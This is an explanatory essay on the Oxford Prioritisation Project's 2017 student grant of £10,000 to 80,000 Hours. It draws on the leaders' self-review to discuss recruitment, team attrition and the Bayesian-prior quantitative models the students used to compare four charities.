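# The Oxford Prioritisation Project's 2017 review and its lessons for amateur grantmaking

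## What was the Oxford Prioritisation Project, and what did it hope to achieve?

The Oxford Prioritisation Project was a group of student volunteers at the University of Oxford who spent January to May 2017 deciding where to give £10,000. Tom Sittler was its director and Jacob Lagerros its secretary. The group gave the money to 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on choosing careers in which they can do more good. Five months later, Lagerros and Sittler reviewed the project goal by goal, and were hard on themselves, in *Oxford Prioritisation Project review* (2017).

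The Project came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI research agenda* (2019) reports that the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder in the movement, had made more than 500 grants since 2012, worth over $500 million. Prioritisation research helps funders choose between causes such as malaria nets, farm animals and the dangers of new technology, by comparing causes and charities to find where a given sum does most good. People inside the movement have complained that too little of this research gets done. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, a later post on the EA Forum, complains that after nearly a decade bednets and AI research still headed everyone's list of Christmas donations.

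The £10,000 came from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organisation in Oxford that supports the movement and its local groups. CEA also paid about £500 for snacks, drinks and a final event. Max Dalton and Owen Cotton-Barratt, both at CEA, gave advice. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) lists Cotton-Barratt as CEA's director of research. He could veto the final grant if the students picked an obviously poor organisation, though he said he would have been reluctant to do so. Each member also pledged a secret amount of their own money, from nothing to £200, to whichever charity won.

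The two leaders thought that giving students real money to grant, in a sum of that size, would make them work hard. They hoped even more that it would keep everyone focused on questions that might improve the grant, rather than on whatever was fun or socially expected to discuss.

### From application form to grant

Applicants used an online form to submit a CV, estimate the total length of waterslides in the United States (a test of rough calculation from sensible guesses), and describe a research question they expected to face during the Project and a way to tackle it. Lagerros and Sittler both moved in Oxford's EA circles and expected to know almost everyone who applied, but many applicants were strangers, and they accepted a few of them. For the nine-member team, the leaders also deliberately chose several people who were new to EA's ideas but seemed interested and able, alongside others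 who already knew the advanced material.

The team spent the early months on general study and a search for candidate charities. The leaders listed concepts from prioritisation research, members took turns giving short presentations on them, and newer members got extra reading. Lagerros and Sittler say they deliberately left the search open to charities of any cause or type. They did not expect to find the single best use of money in the world, but they felt that a restricted search would seem less real and more like a student exercise. Meanwhile, the team published its work on a blog. It eventually had 38 posts, including members' current views on where to give, transcripts of discussions, and a few short technical pieces on Bayesian probability, the mathematics of revising a belief as evidence comes in.

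The team had planned to systematically shortlist the organisations with the highest expected impact (the good each might do, averaged over the possible outcomes and weighted by likelihood) in the next stage, but never did. From about the halfway point, the leaders were mostly trying to stop the team from dissolving, and four of the nine members had dropped out by the end. So Lagerros and Sittler picked four charities themselves, based partly on hunches about impact and partly on how much they expected to learn from modelling each one.

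In *Four quantitative models aggregation and final decision*, the May 2017 post that announced the result, the Project acknowledged that a principled choice had proved too difficult. The shortlist had at first included the Good Food Institute, which promotes competitive alternatives to animal-based meat, dairy and eggs, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Good Food Institute* (2016). The post explained that the students found the institute's impact too hard to understand and replaced it with Animal Charity Evaluators, which researches charities that try to reduce animal suffering and recommends those it thinks most cost-effective. The shortlist also included 80,000 Hours and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley whose stated mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI "has a positive impact on the world" (MIRI, 2017).

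In the last few weeks, the remaining members built a quantitative model of each of the four charities to calculate how much good it does per pound, using stated but uncertain inputs. They settled the final inputs in one session of about six hours, and chose 80,000 Hours based on the results.

### Six goals

In January, before the Project started, Sittler wrote down six goals for it. Lagerros and Sittler reproduce his list, in which five of the goals are ordinary and the sixth is about the experiment itself.

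The first goal was to publish concrete reasoning about where money should go. Readers would learn from it directly, and some might then publish their own. Sittler thought that surprisingly few people in EA explained their donation decisions in any detail.

He also hoped to produce prioritisation researchers. Someone who did outstanding work on the team might be more likely to get a job at CEA, Open Philanthropy or GiveWell, which searches for the charities that do the most good per pound. This goal strongly influenced the leaders' choice of team members and was a large part of why they admitted beginners.

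The next goal was to train people who earn to give, which means choosing a well-paid career in order to donate much of the income. Sittler did not think the average member of a local EA group had much use for expertise in donation decisions, and he wrote that most people should probably defer to a charity evaluator. But people who give larger sums gain more from each hour spent deciding where to donate, and the Project would give them practice. When it began, its leaders believed that about three members might earn to give.

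The fourth goal was to give local groups something to do. Sittler argued that altruistic societies often volunteer, protest or raise funds even when the effect on the world is negligible, because the activity keeps members busy, gives them a group to belong to, and gives the leaders status. In a movement that prides itself on effectiveness, much of this would look hypocritical. CEA and other organisations had full-time staff working with local groups, but as far as Sittler knew, they had not come up with new activities for them. Researching a grant gave groups an activity that was not just another form of outreach.

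The fifth goal was to raise the intellectual level of those groups. Sittler called most of the EA community "intellectually passive", with a superficial grasp of prioritisation and a reliance on rules of thumb and authority. He thought the average conversation would improve if more people had done some prioritisation and could, for example, follow GiveWell's spreadsheets. In the review, the two leaders describe Oxford's introductory events, fundraising, and social evenings spent discussing philosophy, news of EA organisations and familiar arguments, especially extreme ones. They wanted to hear what individuals really believed on the central questions and what would change their minds. They also wanted members to take on small research projects of three to twenty hours and post the results online. They hoped others in the local group would get excited, argue over the technical details, send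 feedback, and perhaps start something similar, since nobody expected nine students to achieve all this.

That goal is in some tension with the one about earning to give, since Sittler tells ordinary members to defer to evaluators and then complains that they argue from authority. The two are compatible if members try to understand GiveWell's spreadsheets in order to have better conversations, not to overrule GiveWell. Even then, it is unclear how much an ordinary member was supposed to gain from months of this work.

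The sixth goal was the value of information, meaning how much an experiment's lessons help with later decisions, whatever its direct results. Sittler expected much of the Project's impact to come from this. If a student group could do this kind of work well, local groups around the world could copy it and multiply the other five benefits. If it could not, that was worth knowing too, so the Project could hardly miss this goal altogether.

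The list does not include finding a better use for £10,000 than CEA would have found. A reader discussing the review on the web forum LessWrong noticed this, and described the first five goals as mainly about building the community and developing the people in it. That description doesn't quite fit the first goal, which concerns research that outsiders could use, but the reader was right that the grant was chiefly a means. Judging the Project only by where the money went would therefore hold it to an aim its founder did not list.

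### Considerations and weighing arguments

The first and fifth goals grew out of a complaint about how people in EA argue, which Lagerros and Sittler call a major impetus for the whole Project. They distinguish two types of argument. A considerations-type argument introduces a new fact or piece of reasoning that should, other things being equal, move one's view in some direction, and sometimes indicates roughly how far. A weighing-type argument compares the sizes of considerations that people already know to reach an overall judgement.

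A donor with £10,000 might be choosing between a charity that hands out malaria nets and one that gives students careers advice. One reason to fund the advice is that a student who changes career may go on to donate far more than the advice cost, but an argument against it is that many of those students would have changed career anyway. Both points are sensible, and the donor still does not know which charity to choose.

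To weigh them, the donor has to estimate numbers. Suppose (the figures are invented) that £10,000 of advice leads two students to change their plans, that one would have done so anyway, and that the other will give an extra £30,000 to buy malaria nets. The advice then pays for three times as many nets as the donor could have bought directly. If the student's extra giving comes to only £5,000, the donor should buy the nets herself. The considerations are the same as before, but she now has an answer and can see which guess it depends on.

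Sittler believed that the EA community produced too many considerations and did too little weighing of them. He thought this was because raising a consideration requires fewer questionable judgement calls and offers more conceptual novelty. He hoped that a group with a deadline and a real grant to make would have to do the weighing. This work also suited a team of students who did not expect to break new ground. They could be useful even to people with the most advanced knowledge of EA by turning existing research into a ranking that somebody could act on.

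Dalton was not convinced. He commented on a draft of the review that weighing-type arguments tend to shift people's views less and matter less in practice, partly because people mostly use them to choose between two good options. If so, a community might be right to spend more of its effort on new considerations, since one may occasionally overturn its existing views. Dalton said he held this view loosely, and Lagerros and Sittler grant that reasonable people can disagree.

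The value of weighing charities carefully depends on how much the good options differ. If two respectable charities do roughly equal good per pound, careful weighing gains little and Dalton has a strong case. If one does ten or a hundred times as much good as the other, weighing could be worth more than most new ideas. A member of the team told readers on LessWrong that the shortlisted charities differed by two orders of magnitude in the Project's own models. That favours Sittler, but only as far as one trusts models that the two leaders themselves call extremely speculative.

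### The review as evidence

The review is a self-evaluation by Lagerros and Sittler, who ran the Project. It is dated 12 October 2017 and appeared on Sittler's website, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The two leaders surveyed the other members afterwards, and 3 of 7 answered (seven is probably the team of nine without them). They also relied on their own impressions, conversations with members, and a journal of lessons that Sittler kept during the Project. He had meant to turn the journal into a proper retrospective but decided this wasn't worth the time, so he put the notes online almost unedited, with a warning that he might no longer stand by all of them.

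The leaders reviewed their own project without much self-flattery, but the review has less evidence of how the other members saw it. Four people did not answer the survey. They may well be the ones who had lost interest or left, and their account of what went wrong might differ most from the leaders'. Besides the leaders' views, the review includes little more than Dalton's comment on the draft and a few remarks from one team member in the footnotes.

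Lagerros and Sittler judge that the Project fell short of their expectations in many areas, most of all in developing people but also in research. They are still proud of it as an experiment in a new kind of volunteer work. They believe they learned an enormous amount themselves, and they consider the quantitative models a moderately useful contribution.

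## Why did the team struggle, and did its members learn to compare charities?

Lagerros and Sittler picked the whole team from an online form, with no interviews. Once they began talking to the members in person, they realised that many knew far less about the basic arguments, concepts and facts of prioritisation research than their applications had suggested. The leaders had deliberately admitted some beginners, but they ended up with more than they intended.

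### What went wrong with the form

Lagerros and Sittler suggest several explanations for their mistake. They knew the subject so well that they filled in the gaps in other people's answers. If an applicant wrote vaguely that a charity might not need more money, a reader who knew EA well would immediately think of several precise versions of that argument, and could easily believe that the applicant had made one of them. The leaders were also excited about building a knowledgeable team, so they may have been motivated to ignore signs that they weren't getting one. They also read the forms somewhat as if they were transcripts of casual conversation, forgetting that applicants polish what they write.

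The fourth explanation is that the questions were poor. The waterslide question called for a simple Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from approximate inputs. To use invented numbers, if the United States has 1,000 water parks with ten slides each, and each slide is 100 metres long, the total is 1,000 kilometres. Anyone who has seen this kind of estimate before can do it, and the leaders decided afterwards that the question was too easy to show which of the best applicants were stronger. The question about a research problem was too vague and should have asked for more detail.

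An interview would probably have helped with the first and third problems, because an interviewer can quickly find out with a follow-up question whether someone can explain an idea they have only mentioned briefly. It would have helped less with wishful thinking.

The leaders criticise themselves less for choosing the form than for admitting beginners. They can't think of any evidence against the form that they misread at the time, so it may have been a reasonable choice given what they knew. But they say they did misread some evidence about how hard it would be to train beginners.

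### Teaching the beginners

The mix of experience might not have been a serious problem if the experienced members could have taught the others. The leaders set aside several weeks at the start for this. Besides the talks and extra reading, they expected members to learn quickly from each other and from trying prioritisation themselves. "In fact, we made barely any progress," they write. They think they brought only one person substantially closer to contributing to prioritisation research.

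Lagerros adds in a footnote that several members may well have learned new concepts, practised critical thinking and grown intellectually, but not in a way that would help much with comparing causes and charities. The verdict is therefore about one specialised skill, and it is an impression, since the leaders did not test that skill before or after the training.

It nevertheless made them much more pessimistic about schemes to foster research talent, compared with letting people learn in their own way. They also became more confident that good prioritisation needs a mindset that is extremely rare and that certain kinds of outside intervention can hardly change.

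This seems too strong. The Project had one team and no comparison group, so its leaders could not separate the effects of poor selection from those of poor teaching. After two months, able students given unhelpful presentations might have looked much like unsuitable students given good ones. Some evidence from the Project even counts against the mindset theory, because the less experienced members also made much more progress once the team began building quantitative models. Perhaps a rotating series of talks on abstract concepts was a bad way to learn to compare charities.

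Professionals have had similar trouble. Open Philanthropy gave twelve carefully screened candidates a paid three-month trial, which Muehlhauser describes in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*. They still lacked guides, training materials and examples of finished work, so they were unsure how Open Philanthropy would judge them. Muehlhauser expected that good materials could take years to produce. If a large funder could not easily explain this sort of work to some of its strongest applicants, we can infer little from a few weeks of student presentations about what the Oxford beginners could have learned.

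### The team falls apart

Some members became less engaged, perhaps because they could see little progress. Attendance at meetings fell until the end of the Project, by which time four of the nine members had left. An unexpected number had health or family problems, and others lost motivation. The leaders knew that volunteer projects usually lose people but still found this a frustrating failure. Michael Plant, who had applied to join the team and been turned down, told them on the EA Forum that they were being too harsh. He thought they were judging a part-time student group by the standards of driven EAs, when nobody expects much of a student society.

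The leaders had assumed that people would either work conscientiously or drop out. They thought a dropout would do little harm, since they would lose a worker but no longer have to manage one, so they saw some advantage in a larger team. But they found that demotivated people disliked working but disliked quitting even more, and did the minimum needed to stay. Lagerros and Sittler admit to having done this themselves in the past. Such members still need chasing and still hold a place on the team, so the damage probably began well before the fourth person dropped out.

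The team struggled partly because its goal was so broad. The leaders had assumed that an unrestricted search for the best charity would excite everyone as much as it excited them, but motivation, if anything, rose after they narrowed the task. They regret not doing so earlier. Changing course would have been embarrassing because they had described their ambitions online and to funders and other people they respected.

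They call their choice of the four shortlisted charities a "highly subjective and under-justified judgement call", and say they are satisfied with it because it saved most of the value they could still get at that stage. I think that is fair, given that they were trying to rescue the Project. But choosing four organisations out of a very large field was the Project's biggest prioritisation decision, and the members who had come to learn how to prioritise took no part in it.

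### Careers, donors and the local group

The leaders do not believe that the Project led anyone to consider a career in prioritisation research who would not have considered it anyway. Some members were seriously considering one, but the leaders doubt that they had much influence on this, with a partial exception for one person. Sittler guessed that this member had a 15% chance of entering the field and that, if it happened, there was about a 30% chance that the Project had caused it. Together, these guesses imply about a 4.5% chance that the member would enter the field because of the Project.

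The second number is the counterfactual part of the estimate, accounting for what would have happened without the Project. Leaving it out would credit the Project with a career that the person would quite likely have chosen anyway. Both figures are guesses, but doubling each would raise the result only to 18%, still a modest chance of one new researcher from a team of nine.

The leaders also doubted that the training would improve anyone's future donations. They had thought that roughly three members might earn to give, but by the end only one still seemed more likely than not to do so. They also believed that the practice had failed to improve the team's skill.

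They do think they achieved the goal of giving local groups something to do, but only in the sense that they designed an activity other groups could copy. They had also hoped to raise the level of discussion in Oxford's own group, but this did not happen. At most ten people attended the announcement of the final decision, and the team had little contact with the local community throughout the project. The leaders think they could have encouraged more contact, but they were already very busy.

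Plant offered another explanation, that selecting a team had alienated much of the Project's natural audience. The people most interested in the research had presumably applied to do it, he wrote, and many of those rejected would then have wanted nothing more to do with it. Plant was a rejected applicant who stayed curious about the Project, which counts against his theory, but someone who comments on a long retrospective is hardly typical of rejected applicants.

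What the leaders learned about recruitment gives his point some support. So many strangers applied that the leaders concluded Oxford had a lot of "lurkers", talented people who were interested in EA but uninspired by what the local group offered. The application form found these people, but the Project seems to have had no role for most of them outside the team. An open meeting every fortnight, or small tasks for people who weren't on the team, might have kept a few of them involved, though this would have taken some of the leaders' time.

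### Did real money make people reason better?

By the end, Lagerros and Sittler were much less confident that a large grant would make a group care more about finding the truth. The money did help in one way, because the coming decision gave members an accepted reason to end an unhelpful discussion or side project when doing so might otherwise have seemed rude.

The grant did not stop members from talking about subjects that they liked, felt comfortable with or knew many interesting facts about. The leaders suspect that it affected members' own lives too little. Members made their personal pledges in response, but those were also gifts, and a donor may feel little difference between giving £100 to one respected charity or to another, even if one does far more good. The leaders could not separate the effect of the pledges from that of the grant. One member described a constant "safety net",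 because the money would almost certainly go somewhere good whatever the team did, so fear of a bad outcome gave this member little reason to look harder for an excellent one.

Other students have reported a stronger effect. Courses of this kind are known as experiential philanthropy, which *Can Philanthropy be Taught?* (McDougle and McDonald, 2016) defines as learning about social problems and nonprofits and then deciding which to fund. In Stanford PACS's *Inside the Stanford Course Empowering Students to Become Philanthropists*, one student says that handling real funds added "a powerful sense of accountability" to apply what the class had learned. This doesn't contradict the Oxford result, because a student can feel accountable and work hard but still avoid the question most likely to change her mind.

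The Oxford members found that last part very difficult. The leaders urged them to build discussions around cruxes, the points on which a person's view depends. If a donor would stop supporting a charity on learning that its programme had no lasting effect, then the lasting effect is a crux. Members usually offered general evidence on the topic instead, or some decisive finding that they never expected anyone to make. Lagerros and Sittler say basically everyone did this, often including themselves. They had more success when they asked which input to a model a disagreement would change, and when a meeting had a fixed end.

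### From pet charities to pet areas

The leaders had also worried that members would arrive with "pet charities" and argue against all contrary evidence. This was hardly a problem, as members did not defend their favourites strongly, mostly because they were uncomfortable engaging with competing views at all. Each preferred to keep researching the area they already knew and cared about, while someone else did the same in another area. The leaders call this the "pet areas" problem.

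The Oxford members were extremely reluctant to argue about how projects in different fields compare. Suppose one member studies global health and considers only projects that seem better than malaria nets, while another studies AI and considers only projects that seem better than a favourite AI research group. These two minimum standards are unlikely to represent the same amount of good per pound, so at least one member is probably wasting time. They can only find out by comparing nets with AI research.

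Lagerros and Sittler conclude that attachment to earlier views is less of a risk than they had feared. A reader on the EA Forum thought they should have concluded the opposite, since members gave up particular charities but clung to their causes. The reader seems right, because the Project was supposed to compare charities across causes, and attachment to a cause hinders that more than attachment to a charity.

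Members also moved too far towards Sittler's current ranking of charities when he shared it. The leaders link this deference to the same lack of confidence, which makes sense because adopting the director's ranking is another way to avoid arguing with a colleague. The deference also made agreement within the team weak evidence that members had reached the same answer independently.

### The Berkeley class

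The review contrasts the Project with a student-run class on EA at the University of California, Berkeley, whose organisers had called it "very successful". Lagerros and Sittler thought the class was many times less ambitious than the Project. One of its organisers agreed in a comment, and doubted that the class had made any student more likely to go into prioritisation research. The organisers meant by success that many students accepted EA ideas and acted on them. Shah, Cotra and colleagues report that at least 7 of the 16 students in spring 2016 took the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away a share of one's income, and that two would become active members of the group.

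The commenter had seen a similar problem with ambition at Berkeley. The first class there set aside "probably" about $5,000 for a final project and asked students to propose something they could run with the money. The task was too open-ended. Students wrote proposals to pass the course but never carried them out, and the group spent the money on its running costs in later semesters.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Effective Altruists of Berkeley, June 19, 2015* (2015) gives an account from much nearer the time. The class planned to spend half of its $10,000 grant on the final project, which may be the source of the commenter's figure. Fewer students enrolled than expected, so about $7,000 (70%) was left for the project. Many students struggled with the breadth of the assignment and could not think of anything better than giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation. The organisers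 considered more structure, an earlier start and less money for next time.

The same class did well with smaller decisions. Every week, each student had $20 to give to one of two charities. Once, the whole class had to agree on one recipient and debated for over an hour whether to fund the Methuselah Foundation or the Iodine Global Network. The organisers noticed that students seemed more invested when more money was at stake, but thought that having to persuade each other may also have helped. In a typical week, 12 to 15 of the 18 students came, a high number for such classes at Berkeley. By autumn 2016, according to Alliance magazine's *Case study*, the class included a giving game for small groups and another in which each student had $50 to donate.

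So two groups of students, in different countries, struggled with an open-ended task and did better with a narrow one. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the task was a large part of Oxford's problem, whoever was on the team. Berkeley had accepted everyone who applied, and Oliver Habryka, who taught the class with Ajeya Cotra, believed that selecting the right students was the most important factor in its success. The organisers never completed their planned end-of-class survey, so they can't show how much the Berkeley students learned either.

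### Would a different team have done better?

For anyone repeating the Project, Lagerros and Sittler recommend a small team of fully committed people who all meet a high standard of experience. They suggest choosing members by having each candidate build a quantitative model of a charity and revise it after feedback. The leaders would then judge the models. An alternative is to start with a large group on trial and keep the most promising few, though they worry that this would make the atmosphere unpleasant and discourage cooperation.

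The modelling task is clearly better than the waterslides, because it resembles the real work and the second version shows whether a candidate can learn from criticism. But Open Philanthropy's experience suggests that it would not be enough to judge a candidate's fit. Muehlhauser says that its applicants went through a CV screen, three work tests and usually an interview before the trial, and in most cases the hiring team still could not judge their fit until about two months into the trial. The whole Oxford Project lasted only five months. One of Open Philanthropy's work tests simulated the evaluation of a grant, much as a charity model would. Muehlhauser thought it somewhat informative but feared that it had rewarded people for already knowing particular ideas.

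A team that wants only experienced members may not mind that bias. But accepting it would mean giving up on turning beginners into researchers, which was one reason for the Project, and might also exclude many of the lurkers.

Other student programmes have kept teams small without requiring experience. CHIRP, a research programme at Cambridge, puts students in teams of two to four for eight weeks. It prefers applicants who have done research but does not require it, and an expert in the field meets each team weekly. At Harvard, graduate students advised donors within a single cause at a time. Harvard EA's *PAF off to a good start* (2016) describes eight students working for three clients in the first semester. The programme then wrote a handbook for newcomers and made former participants mentors. The founder had not yet started measuring results systematically, so this does not prove that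 mentoring works. Still, both programmes give beginners a narrower question and more regular help than the Oxford team had, and a future project could try that before turning beginners away.

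## How useful were the students' quantitative models?

The team published 38 posts in about twenty weeks, which met its goal of publishing its reasoning, at least in quantity. But Lagerros and Sittler thought that most of the posts engaged with real questions of prioritisation far less than they had hoped. The exception was the quantitative models, though these were speculative.

They also believed few people read the models, although some newsletters, including MIRI's, mentioned them. They hoped a few more people would read them over time, since the work would stay online. The EA Forum's page *Oxford Prioritisation Project* now links to an archived copy of the Project's website, but the forum still has copies of many posts.

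Michael Plant thought the research had ended up in a "no-man's land", too detailed for most students but perhaps not deep enough for full-time researchers at CEA or GiveWell, whose work it partly repeated. He wasn't sure whom the team was writing for. Another reader on the EA Forum found the first few posts "fine but not terribly interesting" and read little more until the models appeared. This reader wanted fewer and better posts, but also said that a useful comment could take a whole evening of reading and thinking. The lack of comments may therefore be partly due to the work needed to write one.

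### Four charities in one unit

The team modelled 80,000 Hours, MIRI, Animal Charity Evaluators and StrongMinds, which provides group psychotherapy for depression. It expressed the results in human-equivalent well-being-adjusted life years (HEWALYs) per $10,000 donated. One HEWALY is roughly a year of human life at full well-being, or an amount of animal welfare the team judged equally valuable.

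After adjusting for uncertainty, the team ranked 80,000 Hours first, followed by MIRI, Animal Charity Evaluators and StrongMinds. MIRI's adjusted figure was about 181 HEWALYs, but MIRI would have needed more than 1,038 to beat 80,000 Hours.

The models used a common unit but counted different things. The 80,000 Hours model counted only new donations from people who change their plans, based on the charity's own numbers. For Animal Charity Evaluators, the team counted the benefit of moving money from one top animal charity to another. A reader who had built a separate model pointed out that this left out new money for those charities and the value of the research that Animal Charity Evaluators funds. The MIRI model depended heavily on the value of the far future, which the team assumed would contain about 10^17 person-years.

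Professionals disagree widely even about StrongMinds, which may look like the easiest of the four to assess because it treats patients directly. GiveWell later estimated that StrongMinds was about 25% as cost-effective as the best use of GiveWell's next dollar, with a plausible range of 5% to 80%. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies well-being, had argued that StrongMinds was at least as good as GiveWell's top charities.

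### How a huge estimate can lose

Before any adjustment, the team's average estimate for MIRI was about 2 billion HEWALYs per $10,000, or over 200,000 for each dollar. Because hardly anyone would take that figure literally, the team combined each estimate with a prior, a belief about how much good charities usually do, held before looking at the charity in question. The result is called a posterior. As Dickens (2016) explains in *On Priors*, the stronger the evidence, the more confident a donor can be that a charity is better than the prior suggests.

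An invented example shows how this works. A donor rates charities in powers of ten, so 0 means a typical charity, 1 means ten times as good, and 3 means a thousand times as good. Her prior is 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5. She models two charities:

- Charity A comes out at 3, with a standard deviation of 2, so the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower.
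- Charity B comes out at only 1, but with a standard deviation of 0.5.

If these beliefs all follow bell curves, she multiplies each estimate by a weight. The weight is the prior's variance (its standard deviation squared) divided by the sum of the prior's and the estimate's variances. For A, the weight is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 4), or about 0.06, which reduces the estimate from 3 to 0.18. For B, it is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5, which reduces the estimate from 1 to 0.5.

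Converted back from powers of ten, the posterior median is about 1.5 times the prior median for A and 3.2 times for B. The posterior averages, which matter more to someone trying to maximise expected good, are about 2.8 times the prior median for A and 4.4 times for B. B is higher on both measures, although A's original estimate was a hundred times B's.

The answer can change if the donor chooses different standard deviations:

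| Invented case | A, as a multiple of a typical charity | B, as a multiple of a typical charity |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 1,000 | 10 |
| Posterior medians | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Same, but the prior's standard deviation is 2 | 32 | 8.7 |
| Same as the second row, but B's standard deviation is 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

With a wider prior, the donor thinks extremely good charities are less rare, so A wins easily. If she has been overconfident about B, most of B's lead disappears. Both problems came up in the Project's models.

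### Was this fair to MIRI?

The adjustment cut MIRI's average estimate by a factor of about 11 million, which one reader found hard to accept. The reader pointed to the "astronomical waste" argument, which holds that the future could contain so many lives that even a slightly better chance of securing it may be worth more than almost anything else. The reader argued that a donor who hears this after finding a great charity, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, should strongly suspect that she has been looking in the wrong area. But in the Project's method, the prior could cancel out nearly all of that potential value.

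The invented example partly supports the reader. If the estimate for A rises tenfold and its uncertainty stays the same, its posterior median rises by only about 15%. If the standard deviation also rises from 2 to 3, the posterior median falls from 1.5 to about 1.3. The donor then ranks A lower even though she has learned that it may do far more good than she thought. Dickens, who used the same kind of updating for personal donations, discusses a related problem in *Where I Am Donating in 2016*: the Good Food Institute had a higher expected value than vegetarian outreach but also a higher variance.

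The team still had reason to keep the prior. A reader asked how the MIRI estimate would change if the future held 10^11 person-years, or 10^50, and noted that the team had not justified its figure of 10^17. If the estimate is proportional to the number of person-years and the rest of the model stays the same, using 10^11 would cut the estimate from 2 billion to about 2,000. An estimate that can change a millionfold because of one unexplained input should be heavily discounted.

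The astronomical waste argument is best understood as a reason for a wider prior, since it implies that a few charities may do vastly more good than typical ones. The team found that MIRI would overtake 80,000 Hours if the prior's scale parameter, which controls its width, were set above about 1.09, so the grant depended on how wide the team made the prior. One of the team's modellers thought it reasonable to base the middle of the prior on GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, but knew of no principled way to choose the width.

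A reader suggested finding the right prior by checking which one would have best predicted charities' impact in earlier years. This might work for some charities, but another comment pointed out that even after ten years, nobody would know whether MIRI had taken money from more fruitful research, or how good the far future would be.

### Was 80,000 Hours really worth that much?

The winning estimate also had problems. 80,000 Hours scored the career changes it had influenced. A score of 1 meant a change was worth about as much as one Giving What We Can pledge, and the best changes scored 10. The team based all its calculations on Giving What We Can's estimate of a pledge's value.

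A reader objected that this estimate was very uncertain. It had to predict someone's donations over several decades, then allow for people who stop giving, money donors would have given anyway, and the lower value of later donations. The reader wanted to know how much different assumptions would change the result. The model also implied that each top-rated career change was worth more than $500,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation. A student could get that rating by planning to become a major advocate of effective causes, and the reader did not believe such a plan was worth that much.

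Someone from 80,000 Hours replied that the average matters, and a few exceptional people can raise it a lot. Some of those with a score of 10 were likely to donate millions within a few years. Most worked on reducing existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) or on charities that help other charities, and the respondent thought this work did at least five times as much good per dollar as malaria nets. On that view, they would need to give only $100,000 to match $500,000 for nets.

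The point about exceptional people is fair, but the critic sensibly proposed estimating those people's impact directly instead of counting each as ten pledges. The defender agreed that this was the main way to think about the charity's impact, but thought both methods were useful. The claim about causes is a weaker defence, because the Project was supposed to work out how existential risk compares with global health. It could not simply assume a fivefold advantage in one model when MIRI's supporters could have asked for the same advantage.

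Later evidence also suggests that the pledge value was too high. Valuing ten pledges at more than $500,000 meant valuing each at more than $50,000. Giving What We Can estimated in its evaluation for 2023 and 2024 that each pledge produced about $15,000 in donations to effective charities that would not otherwise have happened. Its methods and data had changed since its previous evaluation, so this is only a rough check. At $15,000 per pledge, a top-rated career change, counted as ten pledges, would be worth $150,000. Reducing the 80,000 Hours figure by the same proportion would probably still leave it ahead of MIRI, whose adjusted figure was less than a fifth as large.

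The model's understated uncertainty could matter more. The team had assumed that a career change was exactly as uncertain as a pledge. Another reader objected that some people make much riskier changes with larger possible benefits, and suggested modelling different types of change separately. In its reply, 80,000 Hours agreed that the standard deviation should be larger. The last row of the table shows that an understated standard deviation can account for most of a charity's lead. The team had heavily discounted MIRI for uncertainty, so it needed to be equally careful about the uncertainty of 80,000 Hours.

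### The charity they couldn't model

In February, the Good Food Institute tied with two other charities for first place in the team's trial ranking. *Modelling the Good Food Institute* (Peters, 2017) describes how the team tried and failed to model the charity.

The students first guessed that fully funding the institute would make chicken substitutes arrive five years sooner, then realised that they had almost no intuition for the number. Next, they tried to estimate how much outside investment a donation would attract. New Harvest, another organisation in the field, had helped start companies making egg and dairy substitutes with grants of about $30,000 to $50,000 each, and these companies later raised about $3 million. But New Harvest might have taken the easiest opportunities, and the team couldn't tell when investors would otherwise have provided the money.

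Another approach was to estimate all the research needed to replace animal products and credit the donor with a share. Peters calls this "a bit silly", because it assumes that nobody else will pay, in which case £10,000 achieves nothing. Finally, the students treated the grant as an addition to total research that would bring good substitutes sooner. The result depended on whether products improve steadily, in sudden bursts or ever more slowly, and the students had no good way to tell which.

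A reader called the decision to replace the institute with Animal Charity Evaluators an example of measurability bias, a tendency to favour things that are easier to measure. The reader found this understandable because it is hard to award money based on hunches. Peters had ranked the institute first in February, so there is no reason to think he wanted an excuse to drop it.

Still, the criticism seems right. The team dropped one of its strongest candidates because it was hard to assess, even though the students were willing to model MIRI using a guess about the number of people who will ever live. They could have used a very wide range for when chicken substitutes will arrive, since their prior was designed for such uncertain estimates. The institute might well have lost anyway, given how the prior affected MIRI's result, but readers would have had an estimate to dispute.

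### Modelling from the first day

Lagerros and Sittler advise anyone repeating the Project to start building quantitative models on the first day, even very simple ones. This requires a narrower search. A new team could compare a fixed shortlist of charities from different causes, or search within one small area, such as mental health or biosecurity. Lagerros and Sittler slightly prefer the shortlist because it worked moderately well for them and would let a team start modelling at once.

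The trial decision in February helps explain this advice. Sittler writes in *Oxford Prioritisation Project* that members ranked charities five weeks into the Project, and that most explained their top choice and what would change their minds. They then had four days to read each other's arguments before ranking the charities again. Nobody changed their view. Sittler also noticed that MIRI and the Good Food Institute ranked highly even though the full team had hardly discussed them, which he took as a sign of deference.

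He concluded that many of them, perhaps including himself, didn't really have a picture of the world on which to base an opinion, and instead repeated the most convincing argument they could find. So he asked everyone to build a simple model of their favourite charity's impact without using the internet or their notes. He chose numbers because it is hard to be vague with them.

Lagerros later thought the six-hour session on the final inputs might have been as productive, and as useful for the decision, as the first few weeks of the Project combined. This is one leader's impression, and the session built on models that had taken much longer to prepare. By then, the team was also smaller and had a shortlist and a deadline, any of which could have helped. The case for starting with models is plausible, but the Project did not test that approach separately from the other changes.

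One reader strongly agreed with the advice and proposed a course on measuring uncertain things as the best introduction to prioritisation research. Plant, who had hoped for a more radical choice than 80,000 Hours, suggested a different restriction, that a future team should rule out charities already popular in EA. This would force the team to do new research, but less familiar charities may publish fewer figures for beginners to use.

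The modeller who had doubts about the prior was less enthusiastic. After working on the Project, they did not think it worth investing much more in such models to make decisions, because the time might be better spent gathering evidence that doesn't fit into a model. They would not rely on a model like the team's to decide whether to donate to MIRI, but said that working on it had helped them see the importance of AI safety. The models may have been more useful to the people who built them than to anyone choosing a charity.

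### Professionals try the same comparison

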